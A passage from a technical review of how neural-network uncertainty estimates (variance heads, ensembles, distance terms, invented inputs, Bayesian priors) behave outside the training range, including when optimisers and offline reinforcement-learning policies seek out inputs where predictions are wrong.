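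High values of σ became rarer on tissue images from other hospitals, where almost no image exceeded the threshold, even though the errors became much larger relative to the error bars. A constant error bar did far better. Gustafsson and colleagues don't know why the methods with variable error bars did poorly on this dataset.

In the cell-counting task, about half of the possible counts were missing from the training data, yet σ flagged fewer test images than validation images. The same happened in the chair task, which also had a gap in its training data. An image with 100 cells isn't blurred or faded, so there is no particular reason to expect its features to shrink. If the raw variance output also varies smoothly between the two groups of training images, it needn't exceed its values on either side, as in the one-dimensional case.

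σ flagged 31% of the images with counts beyond the ends of the range, but the error bars were still much too short. Based on the reported averages, only roughly a fifth of the flagged images had a true count within their error bars. Some of the rise in σ could also come from a trend learned inside the range, for example if images with more cells are harder to count. This could also explain the result for the heart volumes, where every test image shows the chamber at its fullest.

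The network's features did contain information about whether a count was unfamiliar. The researchers modelled the density of the training features and flagged test images that fell in sparse regions. In the cell-gap task, this method flagged 51% of the images, and coverage on the rest was 89%. The variance head received the same features but had no training signal to use them this way. On the real photographs, though, the density method improved coverage only slightly.

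Combining five networks with variance heads helped on most of the real datasets. Coverage rose to 82% on skin lesions and 81% on buildings, but was only 55% on the tissue images. None of the ten methods in the comparison kept coverage close to 90% on every dataset.

### Noisy sensors on a spacecraft

A recent test on sensor data found an error in the opposite direction. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues, 2026) trains a small convolutional network to correct a satellite's gyroscope, which measures rotation but drifts by about 30 degrees over a simulated three-hour run. The network reads one second of data from the gyroscope and two star trackers, then predicts the correction and its log variance. On normal data, it cut the average error by about 90%. Its error bars covered 63.8% of the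 true values at ±1σ and 94.8% at ±2σ, close to the ideal 68% and 95%.

The researchers then added three levels of disturbance, consisting of correlated noise, vibration, extra drift and periods in which a star tracker froze. The predicted variance rose with each level, although its distributions for normal and disturbed data overlapped. The errors divided by σ kept shrinking because σ grew faster than the errors, so the error bars became too wide. Disagreement among five networks separated normal from disturbed data more clearly than the predicted variance did.

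It is unclear how far this result applies to unfamiliar inputs, because De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues write both that they kept the disturbed data out of training and that they retrained the ensembles with the disturbances. If the variance heads were trained on disturbed data, a higher σ on noisy signals is ordinary noise estimation. The researchers also found that σ depended on the same gyroscope readings at much the same moments under all conditions. They attribute the rise in σ to noisier readings rather than to a change in which inputs the network uses.

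### Forces between atoms

When a network predicts the energy of a group of atoms, the slope of that energy gives the force on each atom, which a simulation can use to move the atoms step by step. The training targets come from quantum-mechanical calculations and contain almost no noise, so a variance head trained on them can learn little except the network's own error in fitting them.

*Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (Tan, Urata and colleagues, 2023) compared a variance head with an ensemble, deep evidential regression and a density model fitted to the network's features. The easiest test used ten small organic molecules, with training and test geometries drawn at random from the same simulations. The variance head ranked the force errors well on this test, even though its predictions were the least accurate of the four. Jordahn and colleagues later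 also found good in-range ranking for molecular energies.

The test on ammonia required extrapolation. The 78 training geometries had energies between 0 and 5 kilocalories per mole, and the 200 test geometries were spread evenly from 0 to 100. The variance head came last on all four measures, including how well it ranked errors, detected large ones and calibrated its error bars. The ensemble and the density model did best. Tan and colleagues infer that a variance head is good at finding difficult points inside the training range but worse at recognising points outside it.

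They also ran simulations with each trained network. The share that avoided collisions and broken molecules was 50% for the ensemble, 42% for evidential regression, 33% for the density model's network and 25% for the network with the variance head. These percentages measure the quality of the predicted forces, not of σ. They do show a drawback of the NLL for anyone who adds a variance head to a working model, because the predicted forces were less reliable with the same architecture and the same 78 geometries.

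In the third test, on silica glass, the test structures had much higher energies and forces than the training structures, but all four methods still ranked the errors fairly well. A variance head can therefore rank errors outside its training range for one material but not for a different molecule, and its training loss would not show which to expect.

More recent comparisons have focused on ensembles and Bayesian networks. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) compares the two on 7,815 titanium dioxide structures and 7,165 small organic molecules. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of ensemble. In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2021)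 tested ensembles on out-of-range structures in four case studies and found that they often underestimated the error. The spread of their predictions needed separate calibration for each material and each network architecture.

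## Signals built to grow away from the data

Training on the NLL leaves σ free to rise, stay flat or fall outside the training range, so researchers have designed signals that should rise there. Some measure how far an input is from the training data and increase the variance with that distance. Others generate inputs outside the training range and train the network to predict a high variance for them. The most common approach is to train several networks and use their disagreement as the signal. All of these rely on an assumption about the region without data, which largely determines how wide the error bars there can become.

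### Variance that grows with distance

A distance term was one of the four changes that Detlefsen and colleagues made to their network for the x sin(x) comparison. They start from a local estimate of the variance, in which training points count less the further they are from the input. Far from all the data, every training point has a weight near zero, so the local likelihood is almost the same for every possible target. They interpret this as great uncertainty, which for a Gaussian means a large variance. Their network therefore blends the variance head's output, σ²(x), with a preset value η:

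σ̂²(x) = (1 − ν(δ)) · σ²(x) + ν(δ) · η

Here δ is the distance from x to the nearest of a set of representative points. A clustering algorithm called k-means places these points at the centres of groups of training inputs, and training then adjusts their positions. The weight ν rises from nearly 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve:

ν(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(δ − 6.9γ)/γ))

Training also adjusts the scale γ. At a representative point the weight is 0.001, and at a distance of 6.9γ it is one half.

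Suppose the head predicts a variance of 0.25 everywhere and η is 25. At a representative point, the blended variance is 0.999 × 0.25 + 0.001 × 25, or about 0.27. It is 12.6 at the halfway distance and approaches 25 far away, so σ rises from about 0.5 to 5. The blended variance still approaches η if the head's variance shrinks toward zero outside the data. If the head's variance grows rapidly instead, the blend limits it only when the log variance rises by less than 1/γ per unit of distance. Above that rate, the head's variance grows faster than its weight shrinks.

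Detlefsen and colleagues designed this to imitate a Gaussian process. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe the variance of a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel as, roughly, a constant minus the density of the training inputs. It starts high everywhere and falls only near observed data. For a prior variance of 25 and a single measurement with a noise variance of 0.25, the variance at a distance d from that measurement is

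25 − (25² / 25.25) · e^(−d²/ℓ²),

where ℓ is the kernel's length scale. The table compares the two, with scales chosen so that both are halfway up at the same distance.

| Distance, as a multiple of the halfway distance | Distance term | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 1.5 | 24.2 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 23.5 |

The Gaussian process column covers only uncertainty about the function, while the other includes the noise. The Gaussian process becomes less certain as soon as the input moves away from the measurement. The distance term stays close to the head's variance for a while, then switches over fairly sharply. Neither the weight ν nor the Gaussian process formula contains the measured targets, so once the scales are fixed, neither depends on how badly the mean extrapolates.

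### Who chooses η, and what counts as far

The user has to choose η before training and can't check the choice with data from inside the training range. With η = 25, σ never gets much above 5, so the x² network's error of 56 at x = 10 is 11σ. A natural default for η is the variance of all the training targets, which is about 7 for that network and makes the same error 21σ. For the error to be 1σ, η would have to be 56², or about 3,100, and the user couldn't know that without knowing the function beyond x = 3.

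A very large η also affects predictions inside the range, because ν is never exactly zero. At η = 3,100, the blend adds about 3.1 to the variance at every representative point. The head's own variance can't be negative to offset this, so σ at those points would be at least 1.8, when the correct value is 0.5.

Training adjusts γ only to suit the training inputs. If η is well above the noise, the blend gives too much variance to a training input that lies between two representative points. A larger γ then lowers the loss by moving the halfway distance outward, and training includes no errors from outside the range that could move it back.

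Poorly placed representative points can make inputs in a gap count as familiar. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from −4 to −1 and from 1 to 4. With a single cluster, k-means puts the centre at 0, in the middle of the gap, so x = 0 would count as the most familiar input. With two clusters, the centres are at −2.5 and 2.5, so x = 0 is 2.5 away from both, while every training input is within 1.5 of its centre. Later training may move the points, but the user still needs enough of them to trace the shape of the data.

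Segonne and colleagues, including one of the distance term's designers, later described such architectures as hard to tune and unprincipled. Standard benchmarks don't help much with the tuning, because their random test splits contain few inputs far from the training data and so hardly test the distance term. When Detlefsen and colleagues tested their four changes separately on four small public datasets, the neighbour-based batches and the distribution over variances improved the likelihood most, while the distance term did no harm.

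For images, distance is a questionable measure of how new an input is. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, say between 0 and 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the picture a distance of 5.5. Changing a patch of 4 by 4 pixels by 0.8, which might add a small object, moves it the same distance. A network that counts objects should treat these changes very differently. D'Angelo and Henning similarly expect the link between a Gaussian process's variance and the density of the data to weaken greatly in high dimensions.

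Engineers can measure distance between the network's internal features instead, which ought to be unaffected by irrelevant changes such as brightness. This method assumes that unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. In the image tests by Gustafsson and colleagues, a density model of the features flagged about half of the unfamiliar cell counts, but improved coverage only slightly on real photographs.

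### Training on invented inputs

If the loss has no terms outside the training range, a researcher can add some. In *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) add random noise to the inputs in each training batch and train the model to output a wide distribution at these shifted inputs. The method works with any model that outputs an uncertainty. They report that it gave useful estimates for active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples to label next, and that it clearly improved on published results for a flight-delay dataset.

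The size of the noise determines where the shifted inputs land. If the training inputs are spread evenly from −3 to 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 7% of the shifted inputs land outside the range, and about one in 700 is more than one unit beyond it. The other 93% land among real training inputs, where training the network to predict a wide distribution conflicts with fitting the data.

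Suppose an engineer applies this idea to a plain variance head. Each shifted input gets a made-up target with a variance of 25 around the true mean, and these pairs count one tenth as much as real ones. In the middle of the range, where the true noise variance is 0.25, the variance with the lowest loss is then

(0.25 + 0.1 × 25) / 1.1 = 2.5,

so σ rises from 0.5 to about 1.6. Outside the range there are no real targets to compete with, and the best variance is 25. More noise would put more of the invented inputs outside, but most of them would still land among the data: with a standard deviation of 2, about 27% land outside.

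Segonne and colleagues found another side effect in a small test of noise contrastive priors. The error bars improved, but the main prediction became too constrained to fit the data well. They attribute this to the way such models derive uncertainty from the spread of several possible means, so training for more uncertainty also changes the prediction.

One method trains the mean first and applies the penalty outside the training data only to the variance. The network predicts a distribution over the precision, which is one divided by the variance. At training inputs, the loss rewards a good fit to the data and penalises departures of this distribution from a preset prior. At invented inputs, called pseudo-inputs, only the penalty applies. These inputs need no made-up targets, and the penalty leaves the mean unchanged.

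To place the pseudo-inputs, Segonne and colleagues first fit a model of the density of the training inputs. Each pseudo-input starts at a training point and moves step by step in the direction where the density falls fastest, ending in a sparse region next to the data. They claim that this is enough, because a network trained to have the right variance there will also have it further out. In a small regression test, the variance settled at the preset level with pseudo-inputs and at an arbitrary level without them. They report that the idea also holds in higher dimensions and that the results depend little on the number of pseudo-inputs.

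### Beyond the invented inputs and between the data

The claim is plausible, but it depends on how widely the pseudo-inputs are spread. The x² network has σ = 0.5 at x = 3. If every pseudo-input lies at x = 4, with a preset variance of 25, the log variance can rise in a straight line from x = 3 to x = 4, which multiplies σ by ten. If no hidden unit switches beyond x = 4, σ keeps growing tenfold per unit and reaches five million at x = 10, where the error is 56.

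If the invented inputs instead fill the stretch from 4 to 5, the loss is lowest when the variance is flat there. If it stays flat beyond 5, σ is still 5 at x = 10. The slope beyond 5 is still an extrapolation, however, and could be slightly negative. With a slope of −0.5 in the log variance, σ falls from 5 but stays above an alarm threshold of 1 until x = 11.4. Without the invented inputs, σ starts at 0.5 and never reaches the threshold with that slope. The invented inputs can therefore extend the region where the alarm works, but the network still has to extrapolate beyond them.

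These methods also don't settle how high the variance should be. In the small test by Segonne and colleagues, the preset level equalled the largest noise in the training data. An unfamiliar input then looks like a familiar but noisy one, which is a drawback for a user who wants an alarm. The variance ceiling in PETS has the same drawback.

With a good density model, density-based placement can cover a gap well, because pseudo-inputs near the gap's edges move toward lower density and so into the gap. A single Gaussian fitted to inputs from −4 to −1 and from 1 to 4 peaks at 0, so the pseudo-inputs move outward and leave the gap empty. A density model that is too detailed has many small dips between neighbouring training points, where pseudo-inputs may collect. Segonne and colleagues acknowledge that pseudo-inputs can end up in the wrong places, but they used cautious density estimates and saw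 no significant harm.

With thousands of input dimensions, no one can surround the data with invented inputs. In *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) object that invented inputs may not resemble the unfamiliar inputs a model meets in use. One of the methods they tested trains several networks to disagree on uniformly random inputs. When they trained it to count vehicles in images from some traffic cameras and tested it on images from others, its likelihood was no better than an ordinary ensemble's. Random inputs probably have little in common with images from an unfamiliar camera.

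### What disagreement adds to the variance

An ensemble needs no invented inputs. Its members start from different random weights, and the training data force them to agree only where there are data. If each of M members has its own variance head, the combined variance is the sum given earlier for the 20-point cubic, and a short calculation shows why. Pick a member at random and draw y from its Gaussian. The average of y² is then the average of σₘ² + μₘ², and the average of y is μ̄, the mean of the members' predictions. Subtracting μ̄² from the average of y² gives

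σ*² = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ̄)².

The ensemble's total variance is the sum of the average predicted variance and the disagreement between members. Noise that every member has learned correctly contributes only to the average predicted variance. Error that differs from member to member contributes to the disagreement. Error that all the members share does not contribute to the disagreement, and it contributes to the predicted variance only if it occurs on the training data.

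The x² network shows how large the shared error can be. Suppose three members all pass through the value 9 at x = 3 but leave the training range with slopes of 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2. At x = 10 they predict 42.6, 44.0 and 45.4, but the true value is 100. The sample standard deviation of the predictions, which divides by M − 1, is 1.4.

| x | True value | Average prediction | Error | Disagreement | Error / disagreement |
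|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 0.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 | 56 | 1.4 | 40 |

If every member also predicts σ = 0.5, the combined σ* at x = 10 is about 1.5, and the error is still 38 times σ*.

This ensemble works well as an alarm. Disagreement between its members grows steadily with distance from the training range, and if it never exceeds 0.05 inside that range, it crosses that level a quarter of a unit past the edge. It also ranks these inputs in the right order. But the size of the disagreement is wrong by a factor that grows with distance, so multiplying it by a constant can't correct it.

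As training improves and the kinks get closer together, every member's final slope approaches 6, so the disagreement approaches zero everywhere, even though the error at x = 10 is still at least 49. Members with the same architecture continue the function in the same way, and averaging over their random weights doesn't include the possibility that the true function keeps curving. An ensemble that combined ReLU and tanh networks would have a much larger spread, but only because someone chose to include both.

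### Disagreement that stops growing

In the three-member example, disagreement at least increases with distance. In August 2025, Kurniawan and colleagues reported that it can level off or fall. They trained networks to predict the energy of carbon structures, using 4,788 arrangements of atoms from diamond, graphite and one or two layers of graphene. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 tanh units. The researchers built ensembles of 100 models in each of four ways:

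- A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a random resample of the data.
- A dropout ensemble uses one trained network and disables different random units for each prediction.
- A random-initialisation ensemble trains each member from different starting weights.
- A snapshot ensemble saves copies of one network at intervals late in its training.

On held-out structures, the four methods performed about equally well. The bootstrap spread correlated most strongly with the error but was often too small. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest it was too small because many of the structures come from successive moments of the same simulation, so resampling them changes the data very little.

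For the out-of-range test, the researchers squeezed and stretched the crystals, varying the spacing between atoms by 10% in each direction from equilibrium, and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical calculations. For graphene and graphite, the predictions were good near equilibrium, but further away the error often grew faster than the spread. For diamond, most of the reference values lay outside the one-sigma error bars. When the diamond crystal was stretched, the predicted energy flattened where the true energy rises.

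Diamond was the worst case even though it made up about a sixth of the training data. The training structures came from simulations at 300 kelvin and above, with the atoms in motion, while the test used perfect crystals at absolute zero. When the researchers plotted the atoms' surroundings using the two most important combinations of input features, the diamond test points barely overlapped with the training data.

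As the extrapolation became more extreme, the spread first rose a little, more slowly than the error, and then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble and all three materials, though for graphene and graphite only when the spacing varied by up to 20%. A different architecture, the graph network SchNet, was also overconfident, and in some cases its spread levelled off.

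One possible cause is that tanh units saturate far from the data, which would stop the disagreement from growing. To test this, Kurniawan and colleagues looked at the last layer's activations for graphene. The units were saturated at an extreme spacing of 2.0 ångströms, where the spread was low, and had more varied values at 2.3 ångströms, where the spread was relatively high. But they were also saturated near equilibrium, well within the training range, so the researchers consider saturation an incomplete explanation. They did not train the same networks with a different activation, which would have been a more direct test.

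Raising the share of units that dropout disables from the original 10% widened the error bars, especially for stretched diamond. At 80%, the network could no longer learn the energy curve. For compressed diamond, neither the error nor the spread changed much, and the spread still fell under extreme compression. It has also been suggested that the members have too little information to produce varied predictions so far outside the training range, but this has not been tested.

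Disagreement can therefore show that an ensemble is extrapolating, but not reliably how far. Because the spread can rise and then fall with distance from the training data, two structures with the same spread may be at very different distances, one slightly outside the training range and the other well beyond it. If the spread falls far enough, an alarm based on it will miss the inputs with the largest errors. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a measure of distance might help, but that would bring back the problem of choosing one.

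### Making the members disagree

Weight decay suppresses the random differences between networks outside the data. De Mathelin and colleagues do the reverse and reward large weights. For each member, they minimise

training loss − λ · average of log(wₖ²),

where the wₖ are the network's weights. The switch λ is 1 while the training loss is below a chosen threshold and 0 when it is above. The weights therefore grow until the fit begins to suffer, and then training restores the fit. The weights that can grow most are those attached to units that are hardly active on the training data. If an unfamiliar input activates such a unit, its large weights produce large and different outputs in each member.

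For linear models, de Mathelin and colleagues work out how much each weight varies between members. If feature k has an average squared value of sₖ² on the training data and an average weight of w̄ₖ, the variance of its weight is

max(c/sₖ² − w̄ₖ², 0),

where c is larger when the threshold allows more training loss. Suppose c is 0.01. The first feature has s² = 1 and an average weight of 1, and the second has s² = 0.01 and an average weight of 0. The first weight then doesn't vary at all, and the second has a variance of 1. For a typical input, the second feature is about 0.1, so the members' predictions differ by about 0.1. For an input where it is 3, they differ by about 3.

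An input where the first feature is 10 and the second is 0 produces no disagreement among the members, although 10 is ten times a typical training value. This is acceptable in theory because the true function is assumed to be linear and the members to be centred on it. If the true function curves, as x² does, an input that is extreme along an important feature may also have a large error. The method is therefore best suited to inputs that are unusual in directions where the training data hardly varied.

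In the traffic-camera tests, the networks predicted the number of vehicles from features that a standard image network had extracted. Each ensemble had five members with variance heads. The threshold allowed a loss 25% above that of an ordinary ensemble. The table gives the NLL, where lower is better.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble, familiar | Large weights, familiar | Ordinary ensemble, unfamiliar | Large weights, unfamiliar |
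|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other cameras | 1.03 | 1.18 | 6.04 | 3.64 |
| A bus blocking the view | 0.89 | 1.06 | 3.66 | 2.99 |
| Water drops on the lens | 1.25 | 1.27 | 2.25 | 2.33 |

The method does much better on other cameras and modestly worse on familiar ones. But 3.64 is still far worse than 1.18, so the error bars didn't grow enough to make up for the larger errors. The NLL also depends on the mean and on both parts of the combined variance, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from disagreement. De Mathelin and colleagues limit the method to fully connected networks with piecewise-linear activations. It gave poor results when applied directly to image classifiers, partly because their convolutional layers have fewer weights that can grow.

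### The prior determines the uncertainty outside

A Bayesian neural network does not necessarily solve the problem of shared error, because its distribution over weights may not include every function that fits the data. D'Angelo and Henning show this with a simple example in which the prior allows only two functions, g and h, which differ everywhere. A few measurements inside the training range are enough to rule out h, and the uncertainty then disappears at every input, however far from the data. The inference is correct, but the uncertainty outside the training range depends entirely on which functions the prior allowed.

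A network's architecture and the distribution of its initial weights define its prior. For very wide networks, the prior is a Gaussian process with a known kernel, so D'Angelo and Henning could calculate the uncertainty exactly. With cosine units, the kernel resembles the squared exponential, and the uncertainty rises in all directions away from the data. With ReLU units, the uncertainty followed the data much less closely. They used HMC, a slow sampling method, to check that networks of moderate width behaved similarly.

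The ReLU kernel also limits how large the uncertainty can become. For one input, one hidden layer, and weights and biases that all have a variance of 1 (before the usual scaling by width), the formulas give a prior variance of

1 + ½(1 + x²).

At x = 10, the prior standard deviation is 7.2. Data can only reduce the variance of a Gaussian process, so the standard deviation after training is at most 7.2. If the mean continues as it does in the x² network, the error is at least 7.8 standard deviations. The prior standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to x, while the error grows with x². Larger prior variances would raise the limit, but the user would have to choose them without seeing the function outside the training range.

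Changing only the weight distribution can matter just as much. D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same network to a one-dimensional dataset with two priors, one of which shrinks the weights as the network gets wider. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainties outside were vastly different. On handwritten digits, where they could calculate the result exactly for a very wide ReLU network, one familiar test digit had a much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing. (They had deliberately picked the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain clothing picture, so this doesn't show how often it happens.)

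A prior that improves predictions may also weaken the warning. When the data were periodic, a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel had an average squared error of 0.014 on held-out points, compared with 0.029 for a squared-exponential kernel, although both figures varied a lot between runs. The periodic kernel's uncertainty stayed low outside the range of the data because the kernel assumes that the function repeats there. The narrow error bars are correct only if the true function keeps repeating, and either way they don't warn the user that an input is unfamiliar.

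### Two quarks and a chosen exponent

The same dependence on prior assumptions appears in a problem from particle physics. In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026) reconstructed a parton distribution function, which describes how a proton's momentum is divided among the particles inside it. Their function is the difference between the up-quark and down-quark distributions, each including its antiquark, and its input x is the fraction of the momentum that a quark carries. The scattering data cover x from about 0.07 to 0.75, but physicists also need the function outside that range. The researchers generated artificial data from a known function so that they could compare every reconstruction with the truth.

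Each model's output was multiplied by x^α (1 − x)^β, a factor based on physical theory that sends both the function and its error bars to zero at both ends. With α = 1, a Gaussian process with a stationary kernel has a prior σ roughly proportional to x at small x, so σ shrinks by a factor of about 100 between x = 0.07 and x = 0.0007. With α = 0.5, it would shrink by a factor of about 10. The error bars therefore narrow as the input moves away from the data, and at small x they missed the true function. Elmer and colleagues warn against reading this narrowness as precision that comes from the data. Fits with the two values of α agreed inside the data range but differed substantially below it.

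Ensembles of neural networks had the same problem. Elmer and colleagues trained them on noise-free data with three different losses, and the results were nearly identical and matched the truth inside the training range. Outside it, at small x, they all deviated from the truth in the same way, and their error bars didn't cover the difference. The ensemble members agreed because they shared the factor with α close to 1.

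With noisy data, the loss strongly affected the disagreement. Training on squared error produced the narrowest bands. When the loss used the known sizes and correlations of the measurement errors, the bands were narrow inside the range and wider outside, as a warning signal should be. Training on the Gaussian NLL, with a learned variance for each data point, produced wide bands everywhere. The researchers attribute this to the learned variances absorbing the noise in the data without representing its correlations. Wide bands cover the truth more often, but if they are wide inside the range too, they don't help identify inputs outside it.

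As a final check, Elmer and colleagues used the reconstructed functions to make predictions for HERA, an experiment that probes much smaller momentum fractions. Every method except a kernel model based on an untrained network changed the agreement with the simulated HERA data by less than one standard deviation. The Gaussian process had one of the smallest changes, even though its error bars at small x had not covered the true values. A poor extrapolation of the quark difference may hardly affect these predictions, because it is one of several contributions and they kept the others fixed at their true values.

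## When an optimiser chooses the inputs

In the tests described so far, someone collected or generated the out-of-range inputs without looking at the network's predictions. An optimiser instead picks an input because the network predicts a high value for it. A prediction can be high because the true value is high or because the network overestimates it, and the search favours both kinds of input.

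Suppose 1,000 candidates all have the same true value, and the network's errors on them are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Error bars of ±1 then contain the true value for about 68% of the candidates, as they should. But the optimiser picks the candidate with the highest prediction, which is on average 3.2 too high. Error bars can therefore have the right coverage across all the candidates and still be much too short for the one the optimiser picks.

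Out-of-range candidates make this worse because their errors are larger. Suppose 900 candidates are in range, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and 100 are out of range, with errors of standard deviation 5. Typically, the highest in-range prediction is 1.6 too high and the highest out-of-range prediction is 12.5 too high. The optimiser will almost always pick one of the 100 out-of-range candidates.

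The usual remedy is to maximise the prediction minus kσ, where k is a weight the engineer chooses. In this example, subtracting one σ isn't enough even if every σ is correct, because the best out-of-range score is still about 7.5 and the best in-range score is about 1.1. k has to be above 2.4 and has to grow with the number of candidates. If σ has errors, the search also favours candidates whose σ is too low.

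### What a penalty of one σ can reject

The x² network predicts 9 at x = 3, the edge of its training range, and 24 at x = 6. Suppose the true function follows x² up to 3 and then falls to 0 at x = 6, so the second prediction is 24 too high. If the optimiser subtracts one σ from each prediction and σ is 0.5 at x = 3, that input scores 8.5. It scores higher than x = 6 only if σ at x = 6 is above 15.5.

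If an exponential head's log variance rises by 1 per unit of x, the head predicts a σ of 2.2 at x = 6, and the bad option wins with a score of 21.8. The log variance would have to rise by about 2.3 per unit for σ to reach the 15.5 needed to reject that option. A head with a ceiling set by its training data, like the one in PETS, may be unable to output a σ that large. If the noisiest training inputs have a σ of 1, the bad option scores about 23 with such a head.

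A larger weight could compensate for the low ceiling, but it would have to exceed 30. At that weight the penalty also distorts choices inside the training range. An option with a prediction of 4 and a σ of 0.1 would beat the one with a prediction of 9 and a σ of 0.5. If the noise is constant and σ is 0.5 at both inputs, no weight can make the optimiser reject the bad option.

These numbers assume a choice between two inputs. If the optimiser can move freely to the right, the penalised score for the exponential head with a slope of 1 peaks at 29 near x = 9, where the prediction is 39 and σ is 10. With softplus, the prediction grows in proportion to the distance and σ only as its square root, so for any fixed weight on σ the score eventually rises without limit.

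If σ rises on the right of the data and falls on the left, an alarm based on σ can catch about half of a balanced test set. But an optimiser working on the symmetric x² network will go left, where the predictions are just as high and the penalty shrinks towards zero. The detection rate on a random sample is therefore weak evidence of how well the alarm will work on inputs that a search finds.

### Penalties inside a learned simulator

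In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible. In the offline version, the engineer works only from recorded data and can't try the policy out during training. One approach is to train networks on this data to predict the next state and the reward, then train the policy inside this learned simulator. The policy may then learn to reach states where the simulator wrongly predicts a high reward.

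Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty taken from variance heads. They train an ensemble in which each member outputs a mean and a covariance matrix Σᵢ, and they replace the predicted reward r̂ for taking action a in state s with

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖.

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Because the penalty uses the maximum, one member with a high predicted variance is enough to make it large.

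The theory behind the method concerns a general penalty u(s, a). Suppose u is at least as large as the simulator's error at every state and action, and λ is large enough to convert that error into lost reward. The total reward in the penalised simulator is then never higher than the policy would really earn, so a policy can't gain by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. If η(π) is the true total reward of a policy π, and ε(π) is the total penalty that π is expected to meet in the simulator, the trained policy π̂ satisfies

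η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λ · ε(π) for every policy π.

So π̂ does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the penalty is small. Training a variance head on the NLL does not ensure that u exceeds the error outside the data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator has no theoretical guarantee, and they tested whether it works without one.

MOPO averaged about 37 on 12 standard datasets of simulated walking and running robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MBPO, the method it modifies, has no penalty and averaged about 24. MOPO scored higher on 11 of the 12 datasets. Yu and colleagues also built two tasks that require going outside the recorded data. In one, a two-legged "cheetah" was recorded running but is now rewarded for jumping. In the other, a four-legged "ant" has to run at 30 degrees to its recorded direction. The table gives the average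 total reward over six training runs, with the standard deviation.

| Penalty | Cheetah jumping | Ant at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| Variance heads | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| True simulator error | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

The policies trained with variance heads scored higher than the best attempts in the data, which scored 1,809 and 2,312. Variance heads also did better than disagreement, which is surprising because they did poorly on molecules and images.

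Two features of the setup probably helped. The simulated robots have no randomness in their motion, so a variance head has little noise to learn and mostly learns how poorly the simulator fits the data. Each simulated run also starts from a recorded state and lasts only a few steps, which limits how far the policy can move from the data. When Yu and colleagues tested larger angles, the ant nearly matched the best recorded attempt at 45 degrees, but the method failed at 60 and 90.

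### Errors that a policy has learned to exploit

A good final score doesn't show whether the penalty tracked the simulator's errors. Lu, Ball and colleagues measured this in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), including on inputs that an optimiser had found. They trained policies in the simulator without any penalty and selected those whose predicted total reward most exceeded their true total. They then replayed each step of these policies in the real environment (a physics program) and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

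The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error. "Other recordings" are data from different policies that had not exploited the simulator.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variance-head output (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
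| Largest disagreement between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Combined standard deviation σ* | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

For the HalfCheetah robot, all three penalties ranked the errors much less accurately once a policy had sought them out. For the one-legged Hopper, the accuracy of the ranking barely changed. Two robots are too few to show what this difference depends on.

The variance heads did slightly worse than σ*, which combines predicted variance with disagreement. Their largest values were also bunched at the top of the scale, so the penalty did little to separate bad errors from very bad ones. A ceiling on the log variance would produce this pattern.

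Lu and colleagues also tested the penalties as warnings for two groups of steps: the 10% with the largest errors and the 10% furthest from the recorded data. The variance-head penalty detected the first group with an AUROC of 0.89, but the second with only 0.76. The other two penalties showed a similar gap. The gap may be harmless for this use, because a simulator can be accurate in an unfamiliar state, and a policy then loses nothing by going there.

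Much of the benefit of a penalty depends on its settings. Lu and colleagues searched over the type of penalty, its weight, the number of networks and the length of the simulated runs, separately for each of the 12 datasets. The average score rose to 65.2, from 34.2 in their own run of MOPO. The best settings they found used a form of σ* on nine datasets and the variance heads on three. An engineer with only recorded data would find such tuning difficult, since the most reliable way to compare two settings is to try the resulting policies.

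### Disagreement as the penalty for a walking robot

The four-legged robot simulator that Singh examined comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which adapts MOPO's method. Its penalty is based on ensemble disagreement rather than the variance heads' outputs. A penalty based on those outputs would have been almost zero everywhere, because training on sampled predictions had driven them so low that even one step ahead they were 1,827 times smaller than the error.

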